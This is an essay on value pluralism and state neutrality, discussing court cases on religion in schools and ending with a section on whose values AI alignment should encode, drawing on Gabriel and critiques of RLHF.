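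Ruth Chang thinks incommensurable options can still be comparable. Besides being better, worse or equal, she says, one option can be *on a par* with another. She compares Michelangelo with Mozart for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a hack who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Chang doubts that such a small difference could determine whether a sculptor can be compared with Mozart. Since the hack can be, she concludes that Michelangelo can be too.

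Whichever explanation is right, the example of the hack matters for politics because it shows that some options can be ranked even when excellent ones cannot be ranked against each other. A council may be unable to rank a good theatre against good sports grounds, but it can rank the theatre above a pitch that floods every winter.

### If no option is best, why is choosing one wrong?

The woman has to choose a career, and nobody thinks she does wrong by choosing law. Under a view called *optimisation*, she may take an option only if it is at least as good as every other, so she can't justify choosing either law or music. Under *maximisation*, she may take any option that isn't worse than another. Most of us treat careers in the second way, and it is hard to see why a council should follow a stricter rule. If neither sport nor theatre is better, the council does not make a mistake about value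 by building the theatre.

Optimisation wouldn't help the defender of neutrality anyway. The council can also return the money, and if that option is incommensurable with the others, it is no easier to justify.

Arneson (2009), in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, argues against Galston that pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty. Suppose a government is short of lawyers and orders a gifted clarinettist to go to law school. If Raz is right about the two careers, her life will be no worse. Most of us would still think the order wrong, because it is her life or because she would hate the work. A monist, who believes in a single highest good, could object for the same reasons.

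Pluralism does deprive the government of one excuse, that everybody is better off as a lawyer. Galston's argument can be put like this:

1. The state needs a good reason to restrict how people live.
2. No way of life is best for everyone.
3. So the state may not force people into a way of life on the ground that it is best for everyone.

This argument is valid, but it depends mostly on its first premise, which doesn't follow from pluralism. Galston calls this premise *expressive liberty*, a presumption that individuals and groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. The conclusion is also narrow. It leaves the government free to coerce people for other reasons, such as the shortage of lawyers, and it hardly applies to a theatre grant, which a council can defend without claiming that plays are best for anyone.

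Galston's own account of constitutions shows that he can't object to a state choosing between values merely because it is a choice. He describes a constitution as a partial ordering of values, which gives some goods priority over others. Many orderings are acceptable, and reason does not require any one of them. Yet a country has to adopt one and enforce it, even against citizens who would have preferred another. It also has a practical reason to keep the one it adopts. A council that couldn't rank theatres against sports grounds might be able to defend replacing its theatre with a sports ground, and later replacing the sports ground with a theatre worse than the original, even though the two exchanges together would leave it worse off.

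Berlin suggested a more direct link between pluralism and liberty. Since we cannot have every good, we have to choose among them, and he thought this was why people valued the freedom to choose so highly. But a choice can be unavoidable without being valuable. In *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes a mother decide which of her two children will live, and if she refuses he will kill both. She does not benefit from having the choice. The case for letting people choose their own work or partner therefore needs a further claim about why such choices are good for them, such as the one Raz makes about autonomy.

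Berlin also did not think liberty always came first. In a 1962 television interview, reprinted in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said that "freedom for the pike means death to the carp". He gave a second reason for limiting freedom, which a councillor who supported the theatre could quote: people need other goods, such as security, peace and culture, whether or not they want them.

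### Crowder's objection and the reply

George Crowder, an Australian political theorist, argued in 1994 that pluralism gives liberals no support. He examined several arguments that pluralism favours some third value, such as tolerance, diversity or personal autonomy, which in turn favours liberalism. Crowder replied that if pluralism is true, autonomy is only one value among many. A pluralist can always ask why she shouldn't prefer an illiberal value, such as loyalty to a tradition, and the available reasons don't settle the question.

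In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1994) accused Crowder of confusing two claims. The first is that no value takes priority in every conflict, so that justice, for example, sometimes matters less than loyalty. They thought this obviously true. The second, which they thought obviously false, is that there is nothing reasonable to say about which value should take priority in a particular conflict. If my brother has stolen a bicycle, I may owe it to him not to call the police, but if he has killed someone, justice matters more. People can discuss such judgements and agree on them without a general rule that ranks justice and loyalty.

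Berlin and Williams also saw no problem in treating autonomy as one value among others. A pluralist who defends liberalism by appealing to autonomy has to show that it matters more in this case than whatever the liberal's opponent appeals to, not that it always matters most. Anyone can ask why we shouldn't choose the illiberal option, and Berlin and Williams found nothing in Crowder's argument to show that pluralists have special trouble answering.

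Berlin and Williams were right about the two claims, and this answers the charge that pluralism makes moral choice a matter of taste. But it does not give liberals the positive argument Crowder asked for. In effect, they moved the case for liberalism from debate about logical possibilities to history and social reality, where they expected to learn its strengths. Like Crowder, they rejected the argument from tolerance.

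Their reply also makes pluralism less useful to defenders of neutrality. If reasonable people can judge that justice matters more than loyalty in a particular case, councillors can presumably judge that a theatre matters more than a third football pitch in a town that already has two. Crowder's version of pluralism, in which reason cannot settle such conflicts, would cast doubt on the councillors' judgement, but it would cast the same doubt on the judgement that the state should leave people free.

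Crowder later changed his mind and argued that pluralism does support liberalism. His argument from diversity is that if many values are real, we have reason to make room for more of them, and liberal societies make more room than others. His argument from autonomy is that people who face conflicts between values without a ready-made ranking need to think for themselves to choose well. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, he accepts that community is a real value but says that pluralists should also be prepared to question traditions.

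The argument from diversity leaves open where the diversity should be. A world of liberal societies might contain fewer ways of life than one that also had some strict religious states, even if each liberal society was more varied internally. Crowder can answer that a variety of values matters only if it is open to actual people, and that a girl in a strict religious state gains nothing from customs on another continent. That seems right, but it depends on caring about her options, which is already a liberal concern. The argument from autonomy is better, though limited. It explains why people who face hard choices need to think for themselves, but a monk who has taken a vow of obedience may face few of them.

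Galston and Crowder also draw different policies from the same theory of value. Galston thinks liberalism is about "the protection of legitimate diversity" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Pluralism*) more than about autonomy. He would let a church reserve its priesthood for men, although the law forbids a business to hire that way. Crowder would put the autonomy of individual members ahead of toleration for the group. Galston does set limits, observing that the US Supreme Court has protected animal sacrifice as religious practice but that nobody thinks human sacrifice deserves the same protection. The hard cases for both involve groups that harm nobody physically but make it difficult for their members to imagine any other life.

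### Peaceful coexistence

Gray accepts Berlin's pluralism but thinks it undermines Berlin's liberalism. He finds two ideals in the liberal tradition of toleration. One is to tolerate different ways of life in the hope that people will eventually agree on the best. The other, which Gray calls *modus vivendi* (a working arrangement between rivals), is to find terms on which people who will never agree can live together. He wants to keep only the second. He thinks people with different ways of life who share a country need common institutions but not common values.

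Gray applies pluralism to justice as well as to the good life. Suppose a government took a people's land a century ago and gave it to settlers. The descendants of the first owners have a just claim to it, and so do the families who have farmed it ever since. Gray thinks more than one way of resolving the dispute could be reasonable. He therefore denies that a theory of rights can be independent of disputes about the good, and complains that Rawls leaves the important decisions to a supreme court instead of to politics. His argument goes beyond the asymmetry objection, because he thinks the demands of justice can conflict even when people agree about what justice is.

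Terms of coexistence need not be liberal, and Ryan quotes two of Gray's examples. Gray says that Singapore lets people practise their religion but forbids them to seek converts, and suggests that this may partly explain why it has had less religious strife than some liberal states. The Ottoman Empire recognised religious communities called *millets*, each with legal authority over its own members. Gray admits that non-Muslims had a lower status under this system and that people had no recognised right to leave the community of their birth, but he still calls the empire a regime of toleration.

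Ryan replies that the Ottomans also kept the peace by torture and massacre. Even without these, the millets are a poor answer to the fear of moral dictatorship (Sittendiktatur) that started this debate, because they prevent a single one by permitting several small ones. A Jewish or Christian subject did not have to live as a Muslim, but his own religious authorities could rule on how he married, and the only recognised way to leave his community was to join another.

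Gray himself notes that many people now belong to more than one way of life. A man may think of himself as a Western European and remember a Jewish grandmother fondly, yet find that his Serbian or Croat neighbours regard him only as a Bosnian Muslim. Gray thinks it an outrage to force a single identity on him. But a government that wanted to avoid this could hardly assign him to a religious court, and would have to let people leave and combine communities as they liked. Mehta (1997) similarly concludes in *Pluralism After Liberalism* that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes.

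It is also unclear why a pluralist should make peace the aim of politics. Gray says that when peace and justice conflict, neither always comes first. If so, people who would rather fight for justice than accept an unjust settlement are not making a mistake about value. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, adds that the followers of some ways of life do not want coexistence, such as a warrior class that would rather die fighting. Others want it but disagree about what it involves, since one group may see a custom as its own business while a neighbouring group sees it as an intrusion.

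Gray can reply that people in nearly every way of life have some interest in avoiding war. This makes peaceful coexistence a good minimum, and after a civil war it may sometimes be all that anyone can get. But his reply relies on what people usually need, not on the claim that values are plural. Hobbes recommended peace for the same sort of reason, yet he defended absolute monarchy.

### Many good ways of life, and some bad ones

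Raz was a pluralist, but according to a British Academy memoir he rejected neutrality about human goods as a basis for political philosophy. His argument about careers in law and music didn't require neutrality. If both are worthwhile, a state can support law schools and conservatoires without deciding which is better. Supporting both fits pluralism well, because no single life can contain every good and different people will need different options. But pluralism doesn't require this policy, since a pluralist who cared little for autonomy might prefer a small country that did one thing superbly.

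Raz's state would have to distinguish valuable options from worthless ones, and pluralists can do this. Gray says that pluralism is about the diversity of goods and evils, not of ways of life, so some ways of life may be worse than others. He thinks that no life goes well without courage and prudence, and that people without sympathy for others cannot keep up any system of justice. He would judge a way of life by how well it achieves universal goods, reduces universal evils and settles the conflicts among them. This resembles Jaeggi's idea that forms of life are better or worse solutions to problems, except that Gray thinks some of the standards hold for all human beings.

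Pluralism excludes a single ranking of lives that is valid for everyone. If Berlin is right, a ruler who makes all his subjects live like monks because the monastic life is the highest relies on a falsehood. But not every moral dictator needs such a ranking. Devlin defended enforcing monogamy only on the ground that English society had adopted it. A more modern government might say that its country's way of life is one of many good ones, and still punish people who depart from it because it wants that way of life to survive. Pluralism provides no objection to this, but Galston's presumption in favour of liberty and Rawls's demand for reasons that citizens can accept both do.

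Pluralism is equally awkward for ethical abstinence. A philosopher who says that the hero's life and the monk's are both good, and that a life of cruelty is not, is judging ways of life, which abstinence rules out. Habermas thought that ethical reasons depend on particular traditions, while Galston and Gray claim that some hold for any human being. Pluralism does support a more limited restraint. If law and music cannot be ranked, philosophers should not tell every young musician to become a lawyer, because nobody could know that law is better.

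The same limit applies to an official who wants to ban households with several partners. He can't justify the ban just by showing that these households lack the exclusive devotion of a good marriage, because a good marriage also lacks things that they may have. He would have to show that they humiliate or exploit somebody, or that they fail to provide what their own members want from them. Even then, his evidence might justify helping the people a particular household was hurting without justifying a ban on all such households.

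## How do schools and courts handle contested ways of life?

A state that runs schools has to decide which kinds of household appear in the reading books, even if it leaves most adults' households alone. Suppose a class of six-year-olds reads a story in which a girl's uncle marries another man and everyone is happy for them. Some parents will say the teacher has promoted a way of life they reject. But if the school drops the story, a pupil with two fathers may go the whole year without reading about a family like hers.

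A teacher can mention that a way of life exists, read a story that shows it as happy, ask the class to agree that it is good, or correct a child who disagrees. Mentioning it is hardly promotion and correcting the child clearly is, but the story is harder to classify. Stories in which a prince marries a princess also show a way of life as happy, and few people call them promotion because few object to that way of life. Leaving out other kinds of families therefore isn't neutral in its effects, and if a school leaves them out because it considers them inferior, its justification isn't neutral either. Religious parents may still have a good complaint when teachers tell their young children that something the family's faith forbids is fine. American courts have not treated such parents consistently.

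### The Amish and high school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers objected in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (abridged text from Teaching American History). Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy belonged to a related Mennonite church. They took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because they thought high school would draw the children into a world their communities kept apart from.

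In 1972 the US Supreme Court sided with the Amish parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law forced the Amish to give up their beliefs or move somewhere more tolerant. He accepted that children might need another year or two of school to prepare for modern life, but said these children were preparing for life in a separate farming community.

Supporters of "benign neglect" would call Wisconsin's rule neutral because it applied to everyone. Burger held that a rule can be neutral on its face and still violate neutrality if it burdens a religion too heavily. This is close to Patten's evenhandedness, in which the state accommodates people with different needs, but Burger accommodated only religion. He said that a family who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have had no such claim.

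Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children for their views. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes him as saying that children have their own "constitutionally protectible interests." An Amish boy might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and a parent who takes him out of school at 14 largely rules out either career.

### A story about telepathy

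In *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against religious parents who asked for much less than the Amish had. According to Chief Judge Pierce Lively's opinion, a Tennessee county adopted a new series of reading books in 1983. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's reader. She then spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories, including evolution, magic and pacifism. At first some schools let children whose parents objected read an older textbook in the library. The school board voted unanimously to stop this and briefly suspended several pupils who refused to read the new books. Seven families sued. A trial court ordered the schools to excuse the children and awarded the parents more than $50,000, but the appeals court reversed the decision.

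Lively thought the Constitution protects people from having to do what their religion forbids or affirm what it denies. The Tennessee pupils only had to read the stories, discuss them and listen to one another. They didn't have to say that telepathy was real, and they were free to answer from the Bible. Lively concluded that this was only exposure to ideas, and that such exposure does not burden anyone's religion. He distinguished these parents, who wanted their children to learn modern society's skills without meeting some of its ideas, from the Amish, who wanted to keep their children out of modern society altogether. The Tennessee parents could also use church schools or teach at home, although one child returned to public school because his family couldn't afford an alternative.

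The court judged neutrality by what the schools were trying to do. Since the board was introducing pupils to many ideas without requiring them to believe any, it did not matter that the books suited some families much better than others. Frost had said she could not accept other religions "on an equal basis" with her own. Lively replied that the schools asked only for civil tolerance, which means living alongside people of other faiths without having to think their faiths are as good as yours.

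The parents also complained about what the books left out. Their expert witness found little about Christianity or Judaism in them and wanted more. Lively answered that adding more might make followers of smaller religions feel slighted, and that balance "lies in the eye of the beholder". Leaving religion out can suggest that it doesn't matter, but no amount of coverage would seem fair to every family.

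Judge Danny Boggs agreed with the result but not with the distinction between exposure and compulsion. The Catholic Church used to keep a list of books that it was a mortal sin to read. A school that made a Catholic child read one of them would have made him break a rule of his religion, even if nobody asked him to agree with the book. Frost felt the same about her daughter's reader. Boggs seems right that reading is an act and that a believer may object to it. He still thought existing law let the board choose its curriculum, though he regretted that the board had ended a working arrangement that, as far as the evidence showed, had done no harm.

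Judge Cornelia Kennedy gave another reason for the ruling. Even if the books did burden the families' religion, she thought the schools had to teach children to judge difficult questions for themselves, which required giving them such questions. Frost objected to children judging for themselves wherever the Bible supplied the answer. Kennedy's reason may be good, but it isn't neutral, because it favours people who want to examine their beliefs over people who, like the monk with his vow of obedience, think some questions should not be reopened.

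### Uncle Bobby's Wedding

The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. In 2022 the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, which have almost 160,000 pupils, added picture books with LGBTQ characters to English lessons, some for children as young as three or four. The county at first let parents excuse their children but later stopped. According to Walsh's *Supreme Court Sides With Parents in LGBTQ+ Curriculum Opt-Out Case* (2025), it said that the number of requests had become "unworkable". It also worried about what pupils with LGBTQ relatives would infer when classmates left the room. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued, and on 27 June 2025 the Court ruled for them by six votes to three. It ordered the county to notify them before using such books and to let their children leave, until the litigation was over.

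Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called the books "unmistakably normative". In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a little girl comes to terms with her uncle's marriage to a man, and Alito thought the story taught that two people of any sex may marry if they love each other. He also relied on the guidance given to teachers. In *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons*, Howe quotes Alito's complaint that the guidance encouraged teachers to correct children who expressed religious confusion and to call those children "hurtful".

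Alito treated *Yoder* as a general rule, not one limited to the Amish. If a school substantially interferes with the religious development of someone's children, it needs a reason of the highest importance and must interfere no more than necessary. The county could not meet this test, partly because it already let parents take children out of sex education. Alito added that the parents weren't asking to run the curriculum, and the county could keep the books. The Court therefore required the county to let objecting parents take their children out of the lessons, but did not require it to be neutral about same-sex marriage.

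Asma Uddin welcomes this on SCOTUSblog as a way for people with different moral views to share a school. Another SCOTUSblog commentary points out that the county never claimed to be neutral about its message, and that no classroom works like Speakers' Corner, because teachers grade what pupils say partly to change how they think.

How far the ruling reaches depends on which part of Alito's reasoning later courts follow. A court could confine it to schools that tell young children what to think and correct them if they disagree. But an opinion essay in Education Week (2025) argues that Alito accepted that merely exposing children to an idea might violate their parents' rights. On that reading, Vicki Frost would have had a strong case.

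### The dissent in Mahmoud

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, denied that exposure to other people's beliefs violates anyone's religious freedom. The National Catholic Register's *Mahmoud Decision Furthers US Supreme Court’s Protection of Parental and Religious Liberty* notes that she attached the whole of *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* to her opinion so readers could judge how much pressure the book put on a child.

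She doubted that the majority's rule had any limit, because pupils constantly come across things that conflict with some parent's faith. If these storybooks are enough to trigger the strictest scrutiny, she wrote in a Baptist group's (BJC's) quotation of her opinion, "then little is not." A story about a mother who becomes a soldier might trigger it, or one about a Halloween party. Alito could answer that his rule covers only books that teach values, but nearly all books for small children do. Teachers would have to guess which books would trouble which families and warn them each time. A school that couldn't manage this might stop using the books, and the parents who objected would then have decided what everyone else's children read.

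Sotomayor also thought the majority had misunderstood the books' purpose. The county wanted different kinds of families to appear throughout the curriculum, as they do in life, and it could not achieve this by confining gay characters to a single lesson that students could skip. This seems her best argument. A child with two fathers has reason to care whether her school mentions families like hers in passing or treats them as an issue in an optional lesson. If her classmates walk out, a six-year-old may think the school has a low opinion of her, even though they are leaving because of their parents.

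The dissent is less convincing about the guidance to teachers, because a teacher who tells a boy that what he learned at his mosque is hurtful is doing much more than reading him a story. But the lower court had found the evidence "threadbare", and nobody had yet established what teachers actually said in class.

A sensible rule might let parents withdraw a child from a lesson meant to teach a disputed view of marriage, but not from every story in which a married couple happen to be two men. Neither side in *Mahmoud* adopted this rule, and schools would still argue about where it applied. It also wouldn't answer Douglas's old question, which Verfassungsblog's *Silencing Children's Rights* (2025) raises again. The parties in *Mahmoud* were parents and school boards, and the essay criticizes the majority for showing no concern for the children's rights.

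### A crucifix and a bare wall

In Italy, Soile Lautsi wanted her two sons' state school near Padua to take down its classroom crucifixes because she was raising the boys on secular principles. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously agreed with her in 2009, but the court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in 2011, by fifteen votes to two, in *Lautsi v. Italy*.

The Grand Chamber accepted that the crucifix is above all a religious symbol and that it gave the majority's religion greater visibility. But it called the crucifix "essentially passive", since displaying it involves no teaching or compulsory prayer. The judges noted that Italian schools let pupils wear headscarves and made allowance for other religions' festivals. They left the decision to Italy because European states differ widely over religion in schools. The court therefore understood the duty of neutrality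 as a ban on indoctrination. It did not require equal treatment, which would have been hard to show because only one religion had its symbol on the wall.

Joseph Weiler, a law professor who spoke for several governments that supported Italy, argued that a bare wall isn't neutral either, because it favours the secular side in a society divided between religious and secular people. He is partly right, since a child may conclude from the bare wall that religion has no place in serious life, as Frost's expert feared about the reading books. But a bare wall in a school whose pupils discuss religion freely isn't a statement that God does not exist, whereas a crucifix does represent a particular belief about him. A crucifix is better compared with a sign denying God, which hardly any secular parents ask for.

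The court had been stricter about the headscarf. In 2001 it let Geneva forbid a primary school teacher to wear one, calling it a "powerful external symbol". The judges in *Lautsi* said that the cases were different, and small children do look up to their teacher. But the headscarf belonged to the teacher and the crucifix to the school, so the crucifix seems more like a message from the state.

### Living together in France

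*S.A.S. v. France* (2014) shows how far a court may let a state go in favouring one way of life. Since 2010 French law has forbidden people to cover their faces in public, with a fine of up to €150. The applicant, a young French Muslim, said she sometimes wore a full veil by her own choice and took it off for identity checks.

The Grand Chamber upheld the law, again by fifteen votes to two, because France could protect the conditions of "living together". On this view, people who meet in public need to see each other's faces, and someone who hides hers may infringe other people's right to a shared life. The court did not accept that the state could ban the veil in the name of women's equality when women chose to wear it, and it thought a total ban went too far as a safety measure.

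The ban's wording is neutral between religions, since it covers balaclavas as well as veils, but its justification is not, because it depends on an idea of what public life should be like. People who reject that idea still have to obey the ban. The two dissenting judges thought that nobody has a right to make a stranger communicate, and that people may choose to remain outsiders. In Habermas's terms, the majority treated a largely ethical view about sociable life as a moral claim that everyone has on everyone else. Their reasoning resembles Devlin's argument that a society may protect its shared ways, although the penalty here is a €150 fine rather than prison.

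### Quebec's secularism law

Quebec's secularism law of 2019, known as Bill 21, bars teachers, police officers, state lawyers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The ban covers clothing, jewellery and headwear, including crosses, skullcaps and headscarves, according to Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Upholds Québec's Act Respecting The Laicity Of The State*. Supporters say the law keeps the state neutral in a province where, according to the Hindustan Times' *Canada’s Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s religious-symbols ban*, the Catholic Church once controlled much of health care and education.

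The law treats the symbols of all religions alike, but it burdens some people more than others. An atheist gives up nothing and many Christians can leave a cross at home, but a Muslim who believes she must cover her hair has to choose between her faith and her job.

The province protected the law with the "notwithstanding clause" of Canada's constitution, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly used the clause, according to the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026). They struck down only the rule that members of the legislature must uncover their faces, because the clause can't override the right to hold elected office.

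A majority also held that the law infringes Charter rights, but the court did not formally declare this. Three judges wanted to make a declaration, and three thought they had no power to. The seventh, Justice Sheilah Martin, thought a declaration unnecessary because she would have struck down the ban. She relied on a guarantee of equal rights for men and women that the clause cannot override. Two colleagues agreed with her about that guarantee, but the other four did not.

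The court never had to find that the ban was neutral, because the override let it stand either way. The remaining dispute is political. Quebec must renew the override in 2029 to keep it, and The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that the province's new government has promised to broaden the restrictions. An opinion column in the Montreal Gazette says that another law already extends the ban to all school staff, including janitors and cafeteria workers. A janitor's religious dress seems unlikely to teach anyone anything about the state.

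### The Beutelsbach Consensus

Courts can say what a school may not do, but teachers also need to know how to discuss disputed questions. In 1976 the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg invited specialists from the left and right to Beutelsbach, near Stuttgart. The two sides had been arguing over whether lessons should encourage pupils to change society or to support its institutions. Hans-Georg Wehling afterwards wrote down three principles on which he thought they agreed, although they had not voted on a text.

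When a class of 15-year-olds discusses whether the state should spend more on nurseries or pay parents to stay at home, the teacher must not pressure or trick pupils into adopting her opinion. If scholars and politicians disagree, she must present the question as controversial. She should also help pupils work out where their own interests lie and how they could influence the decision. For example, a girl whose mother works nights might find that longer nursery hours would help her family more than cash.

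The rules require schools to abstain from imposing an answer while still discussing the question, much as Habermas wanted for public debate. The teacher may say what she thinks, provided pupils can safely disagree. But the rules are not neutral towards everyone. Frost would have objected to the third, because she did not want her children to judge for themselves on matters she considered settled by the Bible.

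### Which questions are controversial?

Wehling's rule in the Beutelsbach Consensus requires teachers to present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians dispute, but a party can dispute almost anything. In 2018 the Hamburg branch of the Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party, set up a website where pupils and parents could report teachers for lacking neutrality. Defenders of the Consensus replied that it does not require teachers to be neutral about human dignity or the constitution.

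The British philosopher Michael Hand proposes a stricter test. He would teach a question as controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. If disagreement alone were enough, teachers would have to treat the shape of the earth as an open question. Hand concludes that schools should teach that there is nothing morally wrong with gay relationships, because he finds the arguments against them plainly bad. His test protects pupils from false balance, but someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and the parents in *Mahmoud* would say that Hand had simply declared them unreasonable.

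Habermas's distinction helps teachers a little. A teacher can treat it as settled that the law lets two men marry and that their children deserve the same respect as anyone else's, while leaving open what marriage is ultimately for and letting a Catholic pupil explain why his church sees it differently. This is much harder with six-year-olds. Adding "but some people think this is wrong" to a picture book would make it balanced, but it would also encourage the class to debate a classmate's parents.

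### What happens when classes discuss

The best-known study of such discussions is Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy's *The Political Classroom* (2015). Between 2005 and 2009 they followed about 1,000 students in 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They used questionnaires, watched lessons, interviewed teachers and students, and contacted some students again after they left school. They compared classes that often held well-prepared discussions with classes where the teacher mostly lectured.

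Students in the discussion classes tended to be more interested in politics and more willing to listen to people who disagreed with them. Most students did not mind a teacher sharing an opinion, but they distinguished this from pushing it on them. One of the schools was Christian, and its teacher got students to argue about politics within limits set by their shared faith. Parents like Frost might find that model easier to accept than the one in Hawkins County.

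The researchers did not assign students to classes at random, so it may be partly because some students were already keen that their classes had good discussions. An earlier study, published in 2008 by the political scientist David Campbell, has the same limitation. It found that American ninth-graders who felt free to disagree in class knew more about politics and were more likely to expect to vote. Neither study set out to measure whether children drift away from their family's religion, which was what worried the parents in *Mozert* and *Mahmoud*. Both studies also concern teenagers, who can argue with a teacher in a way that a young child listening to *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* cannot.

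## Whose values should a powerful AI system serve?

A teacher who reads *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* aloud makes a choice for one class, and a school board can overrule her. A company that trains an AI system makes the same kind of choice for everyone who uses it. If a woman in Lagos and a man in Oslo both ask whether to take in a frail parent, the same training decisions shape both answers. Some systems also act for people by booking carers, sorting job applications and removing posts from forums. These tasks often require a view about whose interests come first.

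*AI alignment* is the work of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel divides it into a technical question, how to build values into a machine, and a normative one, which values to build in. A developer answering the normative question faces the same dilemma again. It could make its system decline every question about how to live, but then the woman gets no help, and a system that books carers still needs a rule about whether her wishes or her father's come first. Or it could choose one view of the good life and have the system apply it to people who reject it.

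Pope Leo XIV warned of the second danger in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which the Vatican released in May 2026 (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026). Religion Media Centre's *Pope Leo* quotes his fear that those who control AI will "impose their own moral vision". Umbrello's *Industry Self-Flagging* (2026) notes that this criticism applies even if alignment works, since a system could faithfully follow values that only a few people had chosen.

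### Is an AI developer like a state?

Rawls's argument from legitimacy starts from coercion, and a chatbot can't coerce the woman, who can ignore its advice about her father. But officials who coerce people also use AI. Gabriel mentions American programs that recommend whether to grant parole. Critics say these programs depart from the criminal justice system's own idea of fairness. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that norms of justice apply to AI systems in such roles, so the systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

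People can also switch to another AI assistant in a few minutes, whereas escaping a government's laws may mean giving up their home and job. Being able to switch matters less if rival companies train their systems in much the same way. It doesn't help at all when the person affected isn't the user, as when an employer uses an AI system to reject a job applicant.

A private developer is freer than a government to favour one way of life. A Catholic publisher doesn't have to print books by atheists, and a company could sell an openly Catholic assistant to people who want one. A state can't take sides like this because it belongs to all its citizens. But few of us would accept a private electricity company that supplied only Catholics. Private ownership is likewise a weaker defence of taking sides when an AI company has few rivals and people need its product for work.

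The scale of AI systems strengthens the case for neutrality. A council's theatre grant affects one city, whereas a popular assistant can slightly favour the same way of life in millions of conversations, and its users may not notice. Dworkin wanted individual choices to shape the ethical environment, and one company's training decisions could outweigh many of those choices. Scale also makes mistakes harder to escape. If ten employers judge applicants differently, an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another, but if they all use the same system, all ten may reject her.

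Another risk is that the values chosen for an AI system become permanent. Developers replace their models often, so today's choices are usually easier to reverse than a constitution. But a system could become so powerful, or so deeply built into other institutions, that people can no longer correct it. Gabriel compares AI with the Internet, whose original design principles still matter despite governments' efforts to adapt it locally. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices and we may be doing so too. Even a developer with admirable values therefore has a reason to keep them open to revision.

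The case for neutrality applies strongly to an AI system that helps decide who gets parole, but only weakly to one that helps people write poems. A general-purpose assistant is somewhere in between, and its developer's duties grow as people come to depend on it. Quong's objection to paternalism applies almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on coercion. A company that quietly steered users away from choices it considered foolish would be doubting their judgement, even if they could easily leave.

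### One moral theory

A developer could look for the true moral theory and train its system to follow it. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest happiness of the greatest number, is technically convenient. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much numerical reward as possible. If the reward measured happiness, the result would be close to utilitarianism. Rights are harder to encode this way, because a right forbids certain actions however much good they would do. Gabriel infers that training methods may make some values easier to build in than others, so engineers can't simply perfect their methods first and choose the values later.

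Gabriel gives two reasons against relying on a single moral theory. First, each of the main Western theories either has very counterintuitive consequences in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, so a powerful system that followed it would impose it on people who rejected it. He concludes that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

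Fairness between moral views is itself a moral view, as a utilitarian can point out, and Gabriel's starting point, that people are free and equal, is no more neutral than Rawls's. But he asks less of those who disagree with him. They have to accept principles for AI, but they can do so for their own religious or philosophical reasons and keep their own account of why anything is right or wrong.

### What users prefer

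Developers commonly start from people's preferences instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they favour. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats differences between people as noise. The preferences also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes them as a static snapshot, because the training signal does not update after the developer collects it.

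Preferences can be a bad guide even when they are current. Google DeepMind (2020), summarizing Gabriel's argument, notes that they may be malicious or based on false information, and that people living with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. For example, a daughter who has always heard that caring for others is women's work might ask an AI assistant only how to fit more of it into her day. If the assistant simply satisfied her request, it would help preserve the arrangement that lowered her expectations.

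In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong standard. A rater who prefers one answer to another is usually judging which is better for an assistant to give, not saying what she wants from life, so her choice is evidence about what makes an assistant's answer good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with the norms of its role. A system that helps a hospital plan discharges should follow different norms from one that helps a novelist write a villain, whatever their users prefer.

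This describes what raters do more accurately, but it doesn't settle what norms a good general-purpose assistant should follow, which are still contested. If a 15-year-old asks about contraception, for example, her parents and her teacher may disagree about what the assistant should say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to agree on such norms, but recognise that they may not.

### Three fair procedures

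Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. He thinks human rights are the best candidate for a global consensus, since they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support, such as freedom from violence, are mostly limits on what a system may do. Rights to food, housing or health care would give it more guidance, but they have less support.

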